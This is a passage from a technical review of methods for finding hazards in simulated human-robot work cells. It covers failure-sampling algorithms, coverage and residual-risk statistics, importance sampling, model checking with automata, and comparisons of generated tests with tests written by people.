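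*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a later version that favours changes expected to improve the archive most. Adding a scenario that scores 0.4 to an empty cell improves the archive by 0.4, while replacing a scenario that scores 1.7 with one that scores 1.8 improves it by only 0.1. To save simulations, the program can also train a neural network to predict the scores and measures. It fills a provisional archive using these predictions, simulates some of the scenarios in it, and uses the results to correct the network. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) applies this method to human-robot tasks and reports large savings in simulations and time.

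### Random trees that spread out

A rapidly exploring random tree grows towards situations that the search has not yet reached, whatever their score. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes the basic method, which repeats four steps:

1. Choose a target situation at random, such as the worker standing at a certain spot while the arm points in a certain direction.
2. Find the most similar situation already in the tree.
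3. Look for an action that leads from there towards the target.
4. Simulate that action for one step and add the result to the tree.

While large regions remain unexplored, most random targets fall in them, so the tree keeps growing outwards. In the mat cell, about as many targets would fall to the left of the mat as to the right, even after collisions on the right had produced high scores.

The method depends heavily on how it measures similarity. For example, a worker standing 20 centimetres from the target but behind a fence may need several seconds to get there. The survey describes versions that estimate travel time instead of distance, or that avoid situations from which the tree has repeatedly failed to grow. Another version adds a situation only if it differs enough from those already in the tree. For fixed parameters such as walking speed, the program can grow a separate tree for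 each value.

Random trees need access to the state of the simulation and, like tree search, a way to return to earlier situations. They also perform poorly if the simulation can reach only a small part of the space the program draws its targets from. Similarly, a narrow gap next to a fence may be hard to find because few random targets would lead the tree through it.

### Generating samples of all failures

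Some recent methods train a model to generate many failures in roughly the proportions in which they would occur. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. The model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until what remains is a plausible series of disturbances, such as a sensor error for every time step.

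The program first simulates disturbances drawn from a realistic distribution and trains the model to produce disturbances that lead to a specified safety margin. It then specifies smaller margins, simulates the disturbances the model produces, and trains the model again on the runs that came closest to failure. It repeats this until enough of the runs fail. A neural network can represent separate kinds of failure, unlike the single normal distribution that the cross-entropy method usually fits.

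The table shows results for a simulated moon lander that has to touch down on a pad and for an autopilot that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. Coverage is the share of 1,000 failures, collected by random sampling, that had a generated failure close by.

| Method | Lander: runs that failed | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that failed | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
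| Cross-entropy method, two normal distributions | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing, reinforcement learning | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure, so its low coverage is expected. High coverage can come from many variants of one kind of failure. This seems to be true of the 98% coverage for the F-16, because Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups among its disturbances and found none.

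They found two groups for the lander, and two for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. For the pendulum, they reduced each series of 100 disturbances to two numbers and plotted them. The points formed two clusters, which seemed to correspond to a steady push in one direction or the other. Clustering could also help with other searches, because engineers could replay one run from each cluster instead of hundreds of similar ones. Huck and colleagues suggest clustering as an alternative to defining collision types by hand. For sequences of work steps, the error distance might measure similarity.

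The diffusion model used 100,000 simulations each for the lander and the F-16, compared with 320 per search in the mat cell. Random sampling needed two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core, to collect the 1,000 lander failures.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to generate failures from any starting position of two cars at a crossroads. In the scenario with the rarest failures, out of four, random sampling found 1,028 failures in 707 million simulations, or about one in 690,000. Training the diffusion model for this scenario took 16 hours on one graphics card.

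### Measuring what the runs have covered

None of these methods shows when the search has found everything. One way to decide when to stop is to measure how large the gaps between the tested behaviours are. Dispersion is the greatest distance from any behaviour in the space to the nearest tested one:

dispersion = max over *b* in *B* of ( min over *i* of *d*(*b*, *b*ᵢ) )

Suppose walking speed can vary from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second, and the search has tested 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. The speed furthest from any test is 2.0, which is 0.4 from the nearest one, so the dispersion is 0.4. Testing 1.9 as well would reduce it to 0.2. If a hazard affected all speeds from 1.3 to 1.8, any search with a dispersion of 0.2 would have found it, however it chose its runs, because at least one test must be within 0.2 of the middle of that range, and the range extends 0.25 on either side. A dispersion of 0.2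 does not rule out a hazard that affects only speeds between 1.35 and 1.45.

With more parameters, dispersion soon becomes impractical. Halving it takes about twice as many runs for one parameter, eight times as many for three, and about a trillion times as many for the 40 numbers that describe the car's controls in the falsification competition. It is also hard to compute in many dimensions, so the survey gives an average version for a grid of *n* points with spacing *δ*:

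coverage = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ min(*d*ⱼ, *δ*)/*δ*

Here, *d*ⱼ is the distance from grid point *j* to the nearest test. Suppose a grid has four points. Two have been tested, the third is half a grid spacing from the nearest test, and the fourth is a full spacing away. The coverage is then 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5%. A coarser grid makes the same tests look more complete.

Another measure, star discrepancy, shows how evenly the runs are spread. It compares the share of runs in each region with the region's share of the space, and takes the largest difference. If 60% of the runs fall into 10% of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.5. A guided search does badly on this measure because it concentrates on promising regions. Both measures also work for situations instead of behaviours, but full coverage may then be impossible because the system cannot reach every situation. The survey therefore describes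 stopping when more runs barely increase coverage.

Software testers use a similar rule. In fuzzing, a program runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which parts of the code each input reaches. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when the rate falls below ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. *STADS* (2018) puts this on a statistical basis by treating each part of the code like a species that a biologist may or may not have seen yet. If many species have turned up only once, others are probably still missing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds something new is

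(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

Suppose an engineer sorts 200 random runs by where the worker went and what the robot was doing, and finds that four combinations occurred only once. The chance that the next run shows a new combination is about 4/200, or 2%. The chance of a new hazard is no higher than this if any new hazard would also appear as a new combination.

The estimate can be far too high if one run contains many kinds at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and executes about a thousand new pieces of code. This raises the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, which gives 3/100. In tests on eight programs, their estimate's typical error was a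 fifth of the original's.

### Counting safe runs

If 299 random runs all end safely, we can rule out a failure probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the probability were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.

The survey by Corso and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality instead. For *N* runs and a failure probability *p*, it limits the chance of such a misleading result to

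2 × e^(−2*Np*²)

Setting this to 0.05 for *p* = 0.01 gives *N* = ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Both calculations are valid, but there is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality when all runs have ended safely, because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not use that information. The difference in required runs grows for rarer failures, because the exact number is proportional to 1/*p* and Hoeffding's to 1/*p*². For a failure probability of one in a million, the exact calculation requires about 3 million runs, and Hoeffding's inequality 1.8 trillion.

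The survey also mentions a Bayesian version, which starts with a belief about the failure probability and updates it after every run. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at first, it takes 298 runs without a failure to become 95% sure that the probability is below 1%. Earlier evidence that the system is safe would reduce this number.

Even a proven limit of 1% on the failure probability is weak. If the runs represented real visits to a robot cell and a worker made 20 visits a day, a probability just under 1% would mean an accident about every five days.

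A guided search changes the probability of each behaviour as it learns, so neither calculation applies to its runs. If the search is good at finding hazards, 299 safe runs are stronger evidence than 299 random ones. If it has settled on harmless collisions, they are weaker evidence. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied a similar problem in software tests that reuse successful inputs. The chance of finding a particular error rises during such a test, and estimates that assume random inputs greatly understate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on them might stop long before reaching the intended level of risk, which would take orders of magnitude longer. One simple precaution is to follow the guided search with a separate set of random runs and apply the statistics only to those.

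### Correcting for the choice of behaviours

Importance sampling can correct for runs that deliberately favour dangerous behaviours. It weights each failure by *p*(*b*ᵢ)/*q*(*b*ᵢ), the behaviour's probability in real operation divided by its probability in the simulated runs:

*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *u*ᵢ × *p*(*b*ᵢ)/*q*(*b*ᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ is 1 if the run enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

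Suppose workers lean in beside the mat in one visit out of 1,000, but the simulated worker does so in one run out of five. About 200 of 1,000 runs will then include leaning. Suppose the arm hits the worker in 50 of those. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, so the estimate is 50 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.00025, or one accident in 4,000 visits. Its standard error is about 14% of that value. The same precision without importance sampling would take about 210,000 runs.

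The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to estimate it. The diffusion models are meant to approximate this distribution, which nobody can construct exactly without already knowing the failure probability.

A poor choice of *q* can make the estimate misleading. Suppose workers also climb over the fence in one visit out of 10,000 and always get hurt, which raises the true accident rate to 0.00035. If *q* makes climbing ten times rarer than it really is, 1,000 runs will most likely include no climbing, and the estimate will stay near 0.00025 with no sign that anything is missing. If one run does include climbing, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly 30 times the true rate. The survey describes two safeguards, limiting the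 largest weights and combining the estimate with one from ordinary random runs.

The correction also requires the value of *q*(*b*) for each behaviour. The cross-entropy method can calculate this because it draws behaviours from distributions it has fitted. Nelder-Mead computes its next point directly from earlier scores, and tree search mostly follows a fixed formula, so their runs have no suitable *q*. Engineers can still use the results of such a search to design a distribution, then draw new runs from it.

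Multilevel splitting does not need an explicit *q* because it divides a rare failure into more common steps. The program simulates a batch of random runs and keeps, say, the 10% that came closest to failure. It copies these, varies the copies at random in a way consistent with *p*, and again keeps the closest 10%. If this takes six rounds to reach failures, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A few thousand runs per round may be enough, although the method can miss failures whose early stages do not look dangerous.

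Both methods still need *p*(*b*), which nobody knows for a new robot cell. If an engineer guesses that workers lean in once in 1,000 visits and they actually do so once in 100, the estimated accident rate will be ten times too low, no matter how many simulations are run.

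## Combining simulation with exhaustive analysis of a simpler model

A detailed simulation of a robot cell allows too many behaviours for a search to try them all. A simpler model can be small enough for a computer to explore completely, but only because it leaves out most of the geometry, timing and force. Huck calls this a fundamental trade-off between exhaustiveness and accuracy.

In the mat cell, for example, an engineer could divide the floor into four regions (away from the robot, on the mat, beside the mat, inside the fence) and treat the robot as either moving or stopped. This gives eight states, which a computer can check instantly. But the model has no arm lengths, so the engineer has to decide whether a worker beside the mat can reach the robot. The model omits the hazard if the engineer assumes the worker can't. If the engineer assumes the worker can, the model includes the hazard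 even after someone installs a wider mat.

### Model checking

Model checking explores such a simplified model completely. The user describes the system in a formal language and states a safety property, for example that the worker's head is never next to the running drill. A program then checks every sequence of events the model allows and, if one violates the property, returns it as a counterexample. If none does, the property holds for the model, which sampling individual simulation runs cannot guarantee.

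In *SAFER-HRC*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues applied model checking to a robot arm that drives screws into a workpiece while a worker holds it. They divided the workplace into nine areas and recorded which area each part of the worker's body was in. They broke the task into actions, each with conditions for starting it and safety rules to follow during it. The check took a few seconds. In one counterexample, the worker leaned in to watch the screwdriving, and the robot hit the worker's face as it moved away. The group added a rule that pauses the robot when any body part other than the hands is near the workpiece, and repeated the check.

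*Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) applied a later version to a workplace with two workers and a mobile robot. With 69 locations and five body segments, it found 27 different hazards, some in several places or situations. Each round of checking took about 20 minutes. The model still had only a few levels for quantities such as speed and force, and finer levels would have increased the computing time. Vicentini and colleagues suggest that precise simulation and exhaustive checking could complement each other.

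Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler (2020), in *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration*, connected the model checker to a three-dimensional simulator to show the hazards to safety engineers, who they say are usually not fond of formal methods. Users could also test in the simulator whether a hazard is real, but this is slow if the model checker returns only one counterexample at a time, because they have to inspect it, correct the model and run the check again. A deliberately pessimistic model can produce dozens of false alarms, and Huck considers it infeasible to go through them all this way.

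### Listing every sequence that can end in a collision

Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, therefore used a method that extracts all the dangerous sequences at once. Their two-layer approach has four steps:

1. Model the worker and the robot as automata, like the state machines that rule out impossible work sequences.
2. Mark collisions as the states to reach.
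3. Extract every sequence of events that can reach a marked state, up to a maximum length.
4. Replay the worker's part of each sequence in a detailed simulation.

In one test cell, an override button on the control panel switches off the laser scanner's safety stop. The worker's automaton records the positions of the worker and the part, whether the worker is in the scanner's zone, and whether the worker is reaching into the robot's workspace.

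The robot's automaton has three situations: idle, working normally, and working in override mode. Pressing a button is an event in both automata, so it changes the worker's situation and the robot's at the same time. A program combines the two automata into one that covers the whole cell.

This model is deliberately pessimistic. It treats a collision as possible whenever the robot is active and the worker is reaching into its workspace, regardless of speed, force or exact position. The robot may also stop at any time after the worker enters the scanner's zone, so the model includes the case in which the worker reaches the robot first. The simulation can later filter out the false alarms this produces, but it would never test a hazard missing from the automata.

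The third step uses supervisor synthesis, a technique for designing controllers. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) describes a supervisor as a program that observes events in a system and disables some of them so that the system meets its requirements. Normally, the user marks desirable states, such as those in which a product is finished. The algorithm then removes every state from which the system cannot reach a marked one and keeps the rest.

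Huck and colleagues marked the collisions instead, so the algorithm keeps every state and event that can still lead to a collision. Suppose the cell also had an emergency stop that only a technician could reset. After pressing it, the worker could no longer collide with a moving robot, so the algorithm would remove the stopped state and the event leading to it.

For the override cell, the result had 90 states and 182 transitions. Huck's thesis gives the same numbers for the combined model before synthesis, which suggests that the algorithm removed nothing. This is plausible, because the worker can always go back to the panel and restart the robot. The worker can also walk back and forth any number of times before doing so, so there are infinitely many dangerous sequences. The group kept only the 22 sequences of at most ten events, though the thesis gives the limit as twelve.

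One of the 22 consists of these actions:

- start the robot in override mode and draw back the hand
- walk to the storage table, pick up a part and draw back the hands
- walk back to the middle of the cell
- walk to the robot and put the part down in front of it

The robot is already running when the worker arrives, and the scanner cannot stop it in override mode.

### Replaying only the worker's actions

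The automata represent the order of events but not how long they take. In an example from Huck and colleagues, the worker activates the robot and approaches it, the robot stops, and the worker enters its workspace. If the simulator played back these events one by one, the robot would always stop before the worker entered. In reality, the robot might still be slowing down when the worker enters.

The group therefore removes the robot's events and gives the simulator only the worker's events (activate, approach and enter). The simulated robot then reacts according to its own control program, scanner delay and braking distance. The three-case risk metric scores each run, so nobody has to watch every run.

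The automata also leave out continuous parameters such as walking speed, so the simulation has to vary them. A limit of 500 runs allows 22 for each of the 22 sequences. Huck tries the extreme combinations first, beginning with the highest value of every parameter, because these values are often speeds and a fast worker leaves the safety systems less time to respond.

### The comparison with searches in simulation alone

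Huck and colleagues tested the approach in the override cell and the gearbox cell. They compared it with tree search and random sampling, running each method ten times with 500 simulations each time. Extracting the dangerous sequences took at most a second, while 500 simulation runs took about 30 minutes.

The two-layer approach found significantly more unsafe sequences than the other methods in both cells. Tree search came second in the override cell, where unsafe sequences were rarer, and random sampling came second in the gearbox cell. In the thesis, the two-layer approach also found the most unsafe sequences in a third cell, the gearbox cell with a slow light curtain.

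It also found more severe collisions in the gearbox cell. The extreme parameter values seem to be the reason, because a version in the thesis that used random values had slightly lower average risk scores than tree search and random sampling. That version still found far more unsafe sequences than they did, so the automata account for most of the advantage in the number of unsafe sequences found.

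The advantage comes from the automata, which already included the effect of the override button. Tree search and random sampling had information about which of the worker's sequences were possible, but could find the button's effect only by trial and error. The comparison is fair if engineers know how the robot's safety functions work, which they usually do for a cell they designed themselves.

A more demanding baseline would have been to simulate every possible sequence once. The gearbox cell had only 366 sequences, so 500 runs would have been enough. The override cell had 17,441, of which the automata selected 22. At the group's simulation speed, running all 17,441 would take about 17 hours, which an engineer could do overnight. But each sequence would be tested with only one combination of speed and position, and the number of sequences grows quickly as the workflow gets longer. The two-layer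 approach is therefore likely to be most useful for workflows longer than those tested here.

### Where the two models disagreed

The group also checked how often the automata and the simulation disagreed. A false alarm is a sequence that the automata classed as dangerous but that caused no unsafe state in the simulation. A missed alarm is one that the automata classed as safe but that tree search or random sampling found to be unsafe. The numbers for the light curtain come from Huck's thesis.

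| Cell | Unsafe in both models | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override button | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gearbox | 44 | 39 | 11 |
| Gearbox with light curtain | 13 | 70 | 0 |

For the first two cells, the thesis differs from the paper by one in some of the counts, which does not affect the conclusions.

Most of the false alarms in the gearbox cell occurred because the automata divided the workspace into large areas. Two things in the same area counted as touching, even if the simulation showed a gap between them. The automata produced the same 83 dangerous sequences with the light curtain as without it, because they don't model how fast the curtain stops the robot. The simulation confirmed only 13 of them.

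False alarms use up simulation runs. With 83 sequences and 500 runs, each sequence gets about six runs, so the 70 false alarms in the light curtain cell used about 420. The two-layer approach still found more hazards there than the other methods did with all 500. Some of the false alarms may also be real hazards that appear only at a walking speed or position that the runs did not cover.

The missed alarms are more serious. In the gearbox cell, the automata missed 11 of the 55 sequences known to be unsafe, or one in five. The true share could be higher, because the group could count only the missed sequences that another search had found.

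In one of these sequences, the worker bends over the workpiece to reach for something and accidentally presses the robot's start button with an elbow. The robot then starts moving and can hit the worker's head. In the automata, the robot starts only when the worker performs the action "press button", so reaching for the workpiece seemed harmless. Tree search could find the hazard without anyone anticipating this combination because the simulation models the worker's elbow and the button's position.

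A more pessimistic definition of a collision would not have helped, because in the automata the robot was not running. Huck and colleagues argue that the missed alarms reflect how simple their automata were, not a flaw in the synthesis. They are right, and an engineer could easily add an event for pressing the button by accident, but only after thinking of that possibility.

### The cost of a second model

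The two-layer approach needs a simulation model and a set of automata. If the engineers already use an automaton of the worker to rule out impossible sequences, they can reuse it, but they also have to model the robot and the safety specification. Vicentini and colleagues estimate that building their formal model took several days, though they expect to reuse much of it in similar workplaces.

Mistakes in the automata can hide hazards. If an engineer forgets to update the variable for the part's position, the automaton may treat an action as impossible, and the analysis then omits every dangerous sequence containing that action without warning. A condition in one automaton can also unintentionally block an event in another. Huck advises modellers to review the automata repeatedly and make sure the safety specification only observes the other automata and cannot restrict them.

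Engineers also need to understand the robot's control logic well enough to write it down. For black boxes such as neural networks, Huck recommends searching in simulation alone.

*AS2FM* (2025) automates part of the modelling by converting descriptions of robots that use ROS 2, a common set of open-source robot software, into a formal model. In its example, a robot carries a block that falls from the gripper half the time. The checker calculated a probability of 0.499 that the robot would behave as required, because a mistake in the robot's program prevented it from starting the recovery sequence. After the mistake was corrected, the probability was 1. The example still needed 14 separate state machines as input. The tool uses statistical model checking, which samples runs of the formal model instead of exploring it exhaustively. This allows it to handle larger systems but weakens the guarantee.

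The worker is harder to model than the robot because the worker has no program to convert into a model. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) concludes that a completely realistic formal model of a person may not be a reasonable goal. The set of sequences that synthesis returns is therefore complete only for the worker behaviour that the engineers have modelled.

### Searching beyond the list

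Huck and colleagues suggest dividing the simulation budget between the two-layer approach and a search that does not use the automata. In the gearbox cell, for example, 249 runs would cover each of the 83 dangerous sequences three times. The remaining 251 could go to tree search, which might find hazards like the one with the elbow. They did not test how well this works or what division would be best.

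Huck's thesis proposes combining the two methods more closely by starting the tree search with the dangerous sequences already in its tree. The search could then explore variations of them, including ones that the automata classify as safe. However, it might spend most of its runs near the sequences it started with, as it did with the harmless collisions in the mat cell. Another proposal is to learn the automata from simulation runs. An accidental button press in one run could then become an event in the model for the next round.

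*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) describes COMPASTA, a set of tools from aviation in which a model checker generates abstract scenarios from a formal model. A program translates each scenario into signals for a detailed simulation and checks the result against the safety requirements. The scenarios can include component faults, which the Karlsruhe group leaves out.

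COMPASTA selects scenarios to cover the formal model by a chosen criterion, such as testing every specified situation with up to two faults at least once. It can therefore simulate scenarios that are safe according to the formal model. This kind of selection could have found the elbow hazard in the gearbox cell, which began with an ordinary reaching movement that was harmless according to the automata.

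## Automated generation compared with test cases written by people

Engineers can test a system in simulation without a search by writing the test cases themselves, as experts did for the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for self-driving software described in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025). A search is worth using if it finds hazards that hand-written tests miss, or finds the same hazards with less effort. Few studies have checked either, because most compare a search only with random sampling.

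### How an engineer writes a test case

An engineer chooses a situation, scripts what the people or vehicles in it do, and states the expected result. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022) describes three levels of detail for such scenarios. For the cell with the sensor mat, they could look like this:

- Functional scenario, in ordinary language: a worker reaches into the cell from beside the mat while the robot is moving.
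- Logical scenario, with parameters and their ranges: the worker comes from the left or the right, walks at 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second, and sets off between 0 and 10 seconds into the arm's cycle.
- Concrete scenario, with fixed values that a simulator can run: the worker comes from the left at 1.6 metres per second and sets off after 3 seconds.

The expected result of a test case could be that a robot stops before a worker can touch it. Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems, keeps a test's script separate from its expected result. As Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) explain in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*, a "test sequence" block supplies the inputs, and a "test assessment" block checks whether the system has passed.

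Even a short test script involves many decisions. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes tests of a robot that hands table legs to a person. In one test, the person asks for a leg, waits for the robot's signal, says that they are ready, and looks at the leg. In the simulator, this becomes five seconds of speech, a wait of up to 60 seconds, two more seconds of speech, and a head movement with a particular distance and angle. A program drew the distance and angle from permitted ranges, so nobody had to set them by hand.

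The table compares this work with what an engineer does for a search.

| Step | Written test | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the behaviour | The engineer scripts each one | The engineer defines the behaviour space, and the algorithm chooses from it |
| Stating the expected result | The engineer states it for this test, or reuses a general rule | One safety specification applies to every run |
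| Interpreting a failure | The engineer knows what the test was for | The engineer replays the run to find the cause and judge whether it is realistic |
| Adding another test | More of the engineer's time and one simulation run | One simulation run, plus a review if it ends in an unsafe state |

People therefore judge the results either way. But a test written by a person can have a more specific expected result, because its author knows what will happen in it. In the table-leg task, a test in which the person does everything correctly can require the robot to let go of the leg. A rule for all runs has to specify when the robot should let go, and someone has to get those conditions right.

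### The cost of another test

In the joint study by the Karlsruhe group and Chalmers University of Technology, Huck and colleagues simulated 500 sequences in about 30 minutes, or one every 3.6 seconds, not counting the time to build the models. No engineer can write tests that fast, but the speed depends heavily on the simulator. The table-leg tests could last up to 300 seconds each, so 500 of them could take almost 42 hours.

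People also need time to review the results. In the gearbox cell, 44 sequences were unsafe in both the formal model and the simulation. If an engineer needed five minutes to replay each one and work out its cause, the review would take almost four hours, over seven times as long as the simulations. Grouping similar sequences would shorten the review, since many probably have the same cause.

Tests written by people need a simulation model if they run in a simulator, just as the search does. The search also needs a behaviour space, a score and usually some rules to exclude impossible sequences. For most robot cells, however, the practical alternative is a meeting with a checklist, which needs no simulation. Huck concedes that the extra effort is justified only for complex or highly critical systems. Companies under time pressure may be sceptical even then, because a hazard analysis brings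 no short-term economic benefit.

A little human knowledge can make generated tests much more productive. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues wrote four rules for simulated pedestrians next to a road and ran each 1,000 times. A test succeeded if a pedestrian stepped into a nine-metre zone just beyond the car's stopping distance, where a collision is possible but the car can still avoid it. The table shows the results with three pedestrians.

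| Rule for the pedestrians | Lines of code | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 23 | 42.7% |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random time | 82 | 56.0% |
| Walk along the pavement and cross when the car is near | 86 | 85.5% |
| As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 235 | 71.7% |

Replacing a random crossing time with "when the car is near" took only four more lines of code and increased the success rate by half. The longest rule was less successful because only one pedestrian per test could try, although Chance and colleagues consider it more realistic. The car in this study drove straight ahead at a constant speed and never braked, so the results show how often each rule created a dangerous situation, but not whether a real driving program would have handled it.

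### The limits of random sampling as a baseline

Chance and colleagues describe tests written by hand as typically effective but expensive, yet they compare their pedestrians only with random ones. Random tests are the usual baseline. The Karlsruhe experiments compared searches with random sampling and with each other, but not with a safety engineer's analysis of the same cell. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) also compared its tests with random ones, using a manufacturing robot and a home care robot.

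Random sampling is a useful baseline because it is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether the score helps the search. If a guided search does no better than random sampling, either the guidance is useless or the hazards are so common that nobody needs it. But doing better than random sampling does not show that a search does better than a person, or that it adds anything to a person's work. For example, an experienced engineer might spot the gap beside the mat without any simulation.

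The result also depends on what the random baseline can do. With three pedestrians, the rule "cross when the car is near" was twice as successful as random movement, but only one and a half times as successful as crossing at a random time. To keep the comparison fair in the mobile robot study, Huck and colleagues had to stop their random worker from walking into walls. In an experiment with self-driving cars, reinforcement learning no longer outperformed random testing once the random tests also used the simulator's collision sensors.

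Comparisons with people are rare partly because they take a long time. Formica and colleagues report that developing and testing a single cruise control model took eight months. In a study of electric bicycles, the testing work took 100 days, and learning about the field brought the total to more than a year. They argue that researchers should study a few systems in depth with experts instead of collecting results from many benchmarks. Such studies would help explain why a search succeeds or fails on a particular system, but a few cases cannot show how often it is likely to succeed on others.

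### Tests chosen by hand and by a program

The table-leg study by Araiza-Illan and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison for human-robot work. They modelled the person as a belief-desire-intention agent, a program with beliefs, goals and plans. A belief might be that the person wants two table legs or has become bored, and each belief triggers a plan, such as asking for a leg. The tester chooses the beliefs at the start, and these determine what the simulated person will do.

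There were 38 possible beliefs, which can form 2³⁸ different sets, or about 275 billion. The group created tests in four ways:

- Hand-picked beliefs: the researchers chose 130 sets that they expected to cover the task well, which gave 138 tests.
- Random beliefs: a program drew 100 sets at random after the researchers had sorted the beliefs into six groups.
- Learned beliefs: reinforcement learning spent about three hours finding sets that triggered as many of the agents' plans as possible, which gave 134 tests.
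- Random commands: a program strung together commands for the simulated person at random, without the agent model, in 100 tests.

Separate programs checked four requirements during each test. The robot violated two of these requirements at least once. One was that the robot must release the leg in time when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The other was that the robot must not close its hand when the person's hand is too close.

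| Method | Tests | Release requirement: tests that checked it / failed | Hand-closing requirement: tests that checked it / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked beliefs | 138 | 91 / 1 | 138 / 12 |
| Random beliefs | 100 | 7 / 0 | 99 / 10 |
| Learned beliefs | 134 | 24 / 0 | 132 / 11 |
| Random commands | 100 | 1 / 0 | 36 / 20 |

For the hand-closing requirement, the paper lists 138 passes and 12 failures among the 138 hand-picked tests, so it seems to count some tests as both.

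Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the learned tests clearly outperform existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation. They also say that hand-picked tests have a limited capacity to detect violations, but their results do not support this. The hand-picked tests revealed both faults, while each of the other methods revealed only one. Hand-picked, random and learned beliefs all reached the same maximum code coverage.

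However, the difference in faults is small because it comes from a single slow release. If one release in 91 is too slow, the 24 learned tests that checked this requirement had only a 23% chance of revealing it. The hand-picked tests have a clearer advantage in how often they reached the release. The researchers knew that the person has to look, touch and pull at the same time, which is one of eight combinations of the three sensor readings. Random choices would produce that combination for all four legs once in 4,096 attempts.

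The hand-closing fault is more serious for safety, and the group had not known about it before. All four methods found it. The paper calls the random commands less effective because they checked fewer requirements, but they produced the most failures for this hazard, in 20 of the 36 tests that checked the requirement, compared with about one in eleven for the hand-picked tests. The simulated person in the random tests ignored the proper order of the task, which may have put a hand near the gripper at the wrong moment.

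It is also unclear which method takes less time and effort. Learning took three hours of computing time, but the paper does not report how long the researchers took to choose their sets. Learning also needed human guidance, since the researchers set the rewards and made every set begin with a request for one to four legs.

The same group describes the hand-picked tests again in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016). Its abstract mentions a comparison with hand-written tests, but its results contain none. It compares the 138 hand-picked tests with 30 random ones in which the person never asked for a leg. Those 30 tests could hardly reveal a fault in the handover, but they were still a useful addition. The hand-picked tests covered 12 of the 13 combinations of human and robot behaviour that the researchers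 wanted to cover, and the random tests covered the remaining one.

### Experts' tests for an engine controller

One industrial study, *Search based automated testing of continuous controllers*, compared a search with tests devised by domain experts. It tested software from the car-parts supplier Delphi that moves a flap to regulate the air pressure in an engine. The search looked for changes in the desired flap position that the controller handled worst, for example by moving the flap too far or taking too long to settle. Each simulation took about 31 seconds, so a search with 100 runs took around an hour. The study reports that the search gave better results than both random tests and the experts' scenarios.

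This comparison is more relevant than one with random sampling, but it favours the search because the study judged the tests by how badly the controller responded, which the search was designed to maximise. The experts may have written some scenarios for other purposes, such as confirming that the flap works under normal conditions.

Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) report in *CoCoTest* that their tool for such controllers finds critical design flaws that manual testing rarely finds and that otherwise go unnoticed until late. Related work on Delphi's models found several real faults that manual testing had missed, which are better evidence than deliberately seeded ones. But engineers had presumably already fixed the faults that their own tests revealed, so the search could only find faults that manual testing had missed. To find out what the search misses, someone would have to run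 it on the original version, before any manual testing.

### Seeded flaws as evidence

Most of the Karlsruhe results come from seeded flaws, which Huck created by removing part of a safeguard, slowing its reaction or shortening a safety distance. The search algorithm received no information about the flaws. Because the researchers knew what the flaws were, they could count how often each method missed them, which is impossible in a real cell with an unknown number of hazards.

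The weakness of testing with seeded flaws is that the hazards are known to exist. The people who plant a flaw can make sure that the simulated worker can reach it, that the runs are long enough and that the specification covers the resulting harm. For example, they would not plant a hazard that requires a ladder in a cell where the worker cannot carry one. Real hazards may not fit the model in this way. Tree search succeeded in 59 of 60 test runs in the six workplaces with seeded flaws, but this does not mean that it would find 98% of the hazards in a real cell.

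Seeded flaws can also be unrealistic. Huck and colleagues admit that a real robot system is unlikely to have an override button like the one in their test cell.

Experiments with seeded flaws can still produce unexpected results. In the gearbox cell, the search found an accidental elbow press that the formal model had missed, which is some evidence that a search can find hazards its developers did not anticipate.

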